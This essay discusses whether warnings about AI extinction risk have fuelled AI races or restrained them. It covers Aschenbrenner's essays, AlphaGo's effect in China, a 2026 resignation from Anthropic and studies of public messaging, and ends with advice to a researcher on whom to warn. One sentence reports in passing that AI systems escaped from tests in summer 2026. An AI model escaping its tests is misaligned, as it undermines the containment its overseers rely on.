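Governments have armies and can spend more than any founder. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and expected it to automate AI research, which would soon lead to superintelligence. He believed superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that China could steal it because American companies guarded their models badly. He predicted that the US government would be running a national AGI project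 by 2027 or 2028. He also argued that a comfortable lead would let the US slow down for safety when the danger was greatest.

In November of that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. AI companies had also been citing China for years when they argued against regulation or for government help, so the recommendation can't be credited to one set of essays, although the timing suggests a link. The recommendation did not itself create a programme. President Trump's November 2025 order for the Genesis Mission also made a comparison with the Manhattan Project, but the mission's aim was to use AI for scientific research.

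In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing yet, because it encourages developers to neglect safety and makes rival governments less willing to talk to each other. A race that began this way could end in conflict. They reasoned from plausible incentives and did not measure how officials respond to such talk. But their argument fits the remark by Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, that nothing else matters if China pulls ahead in AI.

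China's history suggests that demonstrations of AI did more than warnings to prompt its AI projects. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in front of an enormous Chinese television audience. The following year, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Officials had other reasons for the plan, including economic growth, but many observers compared AlphaGo's effect to that of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed America in 1957. Warnings may still have contributed indirectly, because investors worried about AI had helped to fund DeepMind.

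In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues still found no large government project to build AGI, although they could search only public information. Six years of warnings that AI might kill everyone had apparently not persuaded any government to build it. Aschenbrenner's warning gave governments a better reason, because it implied that the first country to build superintelligence would gain from it. A general who believes him may fear losing the next war by coming second, while one who believes Yudkowsky and Soares has nothing to gain from coming first, since everyone dies whichever country builds it.

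### Warnings that restrained people

The best recent evidence that warnings can restrain AI projects comes from Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, when he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that his post had over 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post when he left OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma's warning that the world was in peril, posted when he left Anthropic in February 2026, had about a million in two days.

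Politicians responded within about 48 hours. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of parliament proposed a ban on developing models that people could not control. None of them demanded a national project to build superintelligence first. President Trump rejected a slowdown that month, but he was answering Amodei's proposals and had long held similar views.

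Coxon may have had less to do with this than it appears from the numbers. AI systems had escaped from tests that summer, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already signed the letter asking for a slower pace. Three of his former colleagues publicly supported his account, including Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Lichtenberg also points to anger about data centres. Polls found that at least 71% of Americans opposed having one built nearby, and many worried about electricity bills. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter of 2026, so worries about power and land were already limiting AI before Coxon wrote.

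Lichtenberg adds that people may have believed the warning partly because they kept seeing it. Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran call this an "availability cascade". It can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right. His warning of extinction reached a very large public without an obvious rush to build AI, but it is too early to rule out a rush, because a founder inspired by Coxon might spend a year raising money in private.

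Before Coxon's post, there was good reason to doubt that talk of extinction would move the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to connect an unprecedented danger with their own lives. It also found that hardly anyone searched the internet for "AI regulation" after the famous open letters of 2023, but searches rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported on a teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot.

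These results need some care. Two of the authors work for a foundation that campaigns on AI, and another works for a communications agency, so they know the field but also have a strategy to promote. Reactions to a message in a survey are a poor guide to what people will do months later. The research also tested whether messages mobilise voters, not whether they inspire anyone to build a laboratory. In the authors' surveys of five countries, about 60% of people were already concerned about losing control of AI. The public seems to have believed the warning for some time but ranked it below more immediate problems. Anger over data centres in 2026 may have given that concern a specific target.

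### Whether publicity does more harm than good

Some people in AI safety think the early publicity backfired. Yudkowsky himself has said that the launch of OpenAI badly damaged humanity's chances, because it replaced a growing spirit of cooperation among researchers with a contest over who would own the technology. Others have worried that warning too early would use up public trust. If scientists and politicians announce that extinction is near and nothing happens for ten years, people may dismiss the next warning, which might be correct. That has not happened so far, partly because AI kept improving and gave people new reasons to worry.

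Katja Grace thinks that involving the public is not very dangerous, as she wrote in the November 2026 post in which she also doubted that a halt to AI would become permanent. The history of the laboratories partly supports her, since the warnings that led most directly to new projects passed between a few rich or well-connected people. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel in person, Hassabis alarmed Musk in a private conversation, and Altman proposed OpenAI in an email. Ordinary voters frightened of AI can write to their representatives but cannot start a frontier laboratory.

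The objection to Grace is that public warnings reach founders too. Musk and Altman both read *Superintelligence*. Only one reader in a million has to be rich and think poorly of Google for a new company to start, and by the logic of the unilateralist's curse, the founder will be the reader most confident in himself. This objection was serious in 2014 but is much weaker now, because every government and large investor has heard that AI may be the most powerful technology in history, usually from the companies selling it. Potential builders learn little from another public warning, while many voters are hearing the details for the first time.

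Kayser-Bril, who heads journalism at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects to the warnings for a different reason. He argues that AI companies talk about the end of civilisation so that politicians neglect discrimination, deepfakes and other harms that AI already causes. He considers this a better method than that of tobacco companies, which used to defend themselves by calling for more research into whether cigarettes were harmful. As evidence, he notes that government documents on AI risk from 2016 and 2021 did not mention societal collapse. By September 2023 the president of the European Commission was repeating the industry's warning about extinction, moments before she praised voluntary rules that the companies had helped to design.

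Kayser-Bril is right that companies benefit when politicians see them as the only people able to control a terrifying technology. But the warnings cannot have begun as a corporate strategy, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom published them before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Altman also told Musk of his fears in private, where regulators would not hear them. Kayser-Bril thinks the companies helped to weaken the European Union's AI Act, but the final version gave the developers of the most powerful models special duties that the Commission's original 2021 proposal had not included.

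Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about distraction directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), showing headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in three experiments. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which continued to concern them more. This answers Kayser-Bril as far as the public goes, but his examples are about ministers, and the study leaves open whether ministers with little time can be distracted.

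### Choosing an audience and a message

The researcher with the troubling test results can use this history to decide whom to tell. She should ask what each listener could do if he believed her. A regulator could demand an outside test, and a voter could support a law. A billionaire could also start a laboratory, and several have. If she wants to warn rich or powerful people in private, she should have a specific request ready that does not involve building anything, because Altman and Musk had no such request in 2015 and decided to start a laboratory.

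She should also be careful about blaming a particular company. If the results show that her employer broke its own rules, people need to know. But if any developer using the same methods would get a similar result, she should say so, or some listeners will conclude that the only problem is who is in charge.

Concrete details will probably reach more people than the word "extinction". She can describe what the model did in the tests and what would have happened if the computers had belonged to a hospital. If she thinks the model's successors could kill everyone, she should also say so and give her reasons, since people will trust her less if they later discover that she talked about jobs as a tactic. She could also ask colleagues who have seen the results to confirm them publicly, as Coxon's did.

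Someone may then offer her money to build a safer version. She should be at least as suspicious of that offer as she was of the model, and ask whether the new company would speed up its rivals, whether it would improve their conduct, and whether it would really stop if its own tests went badly.
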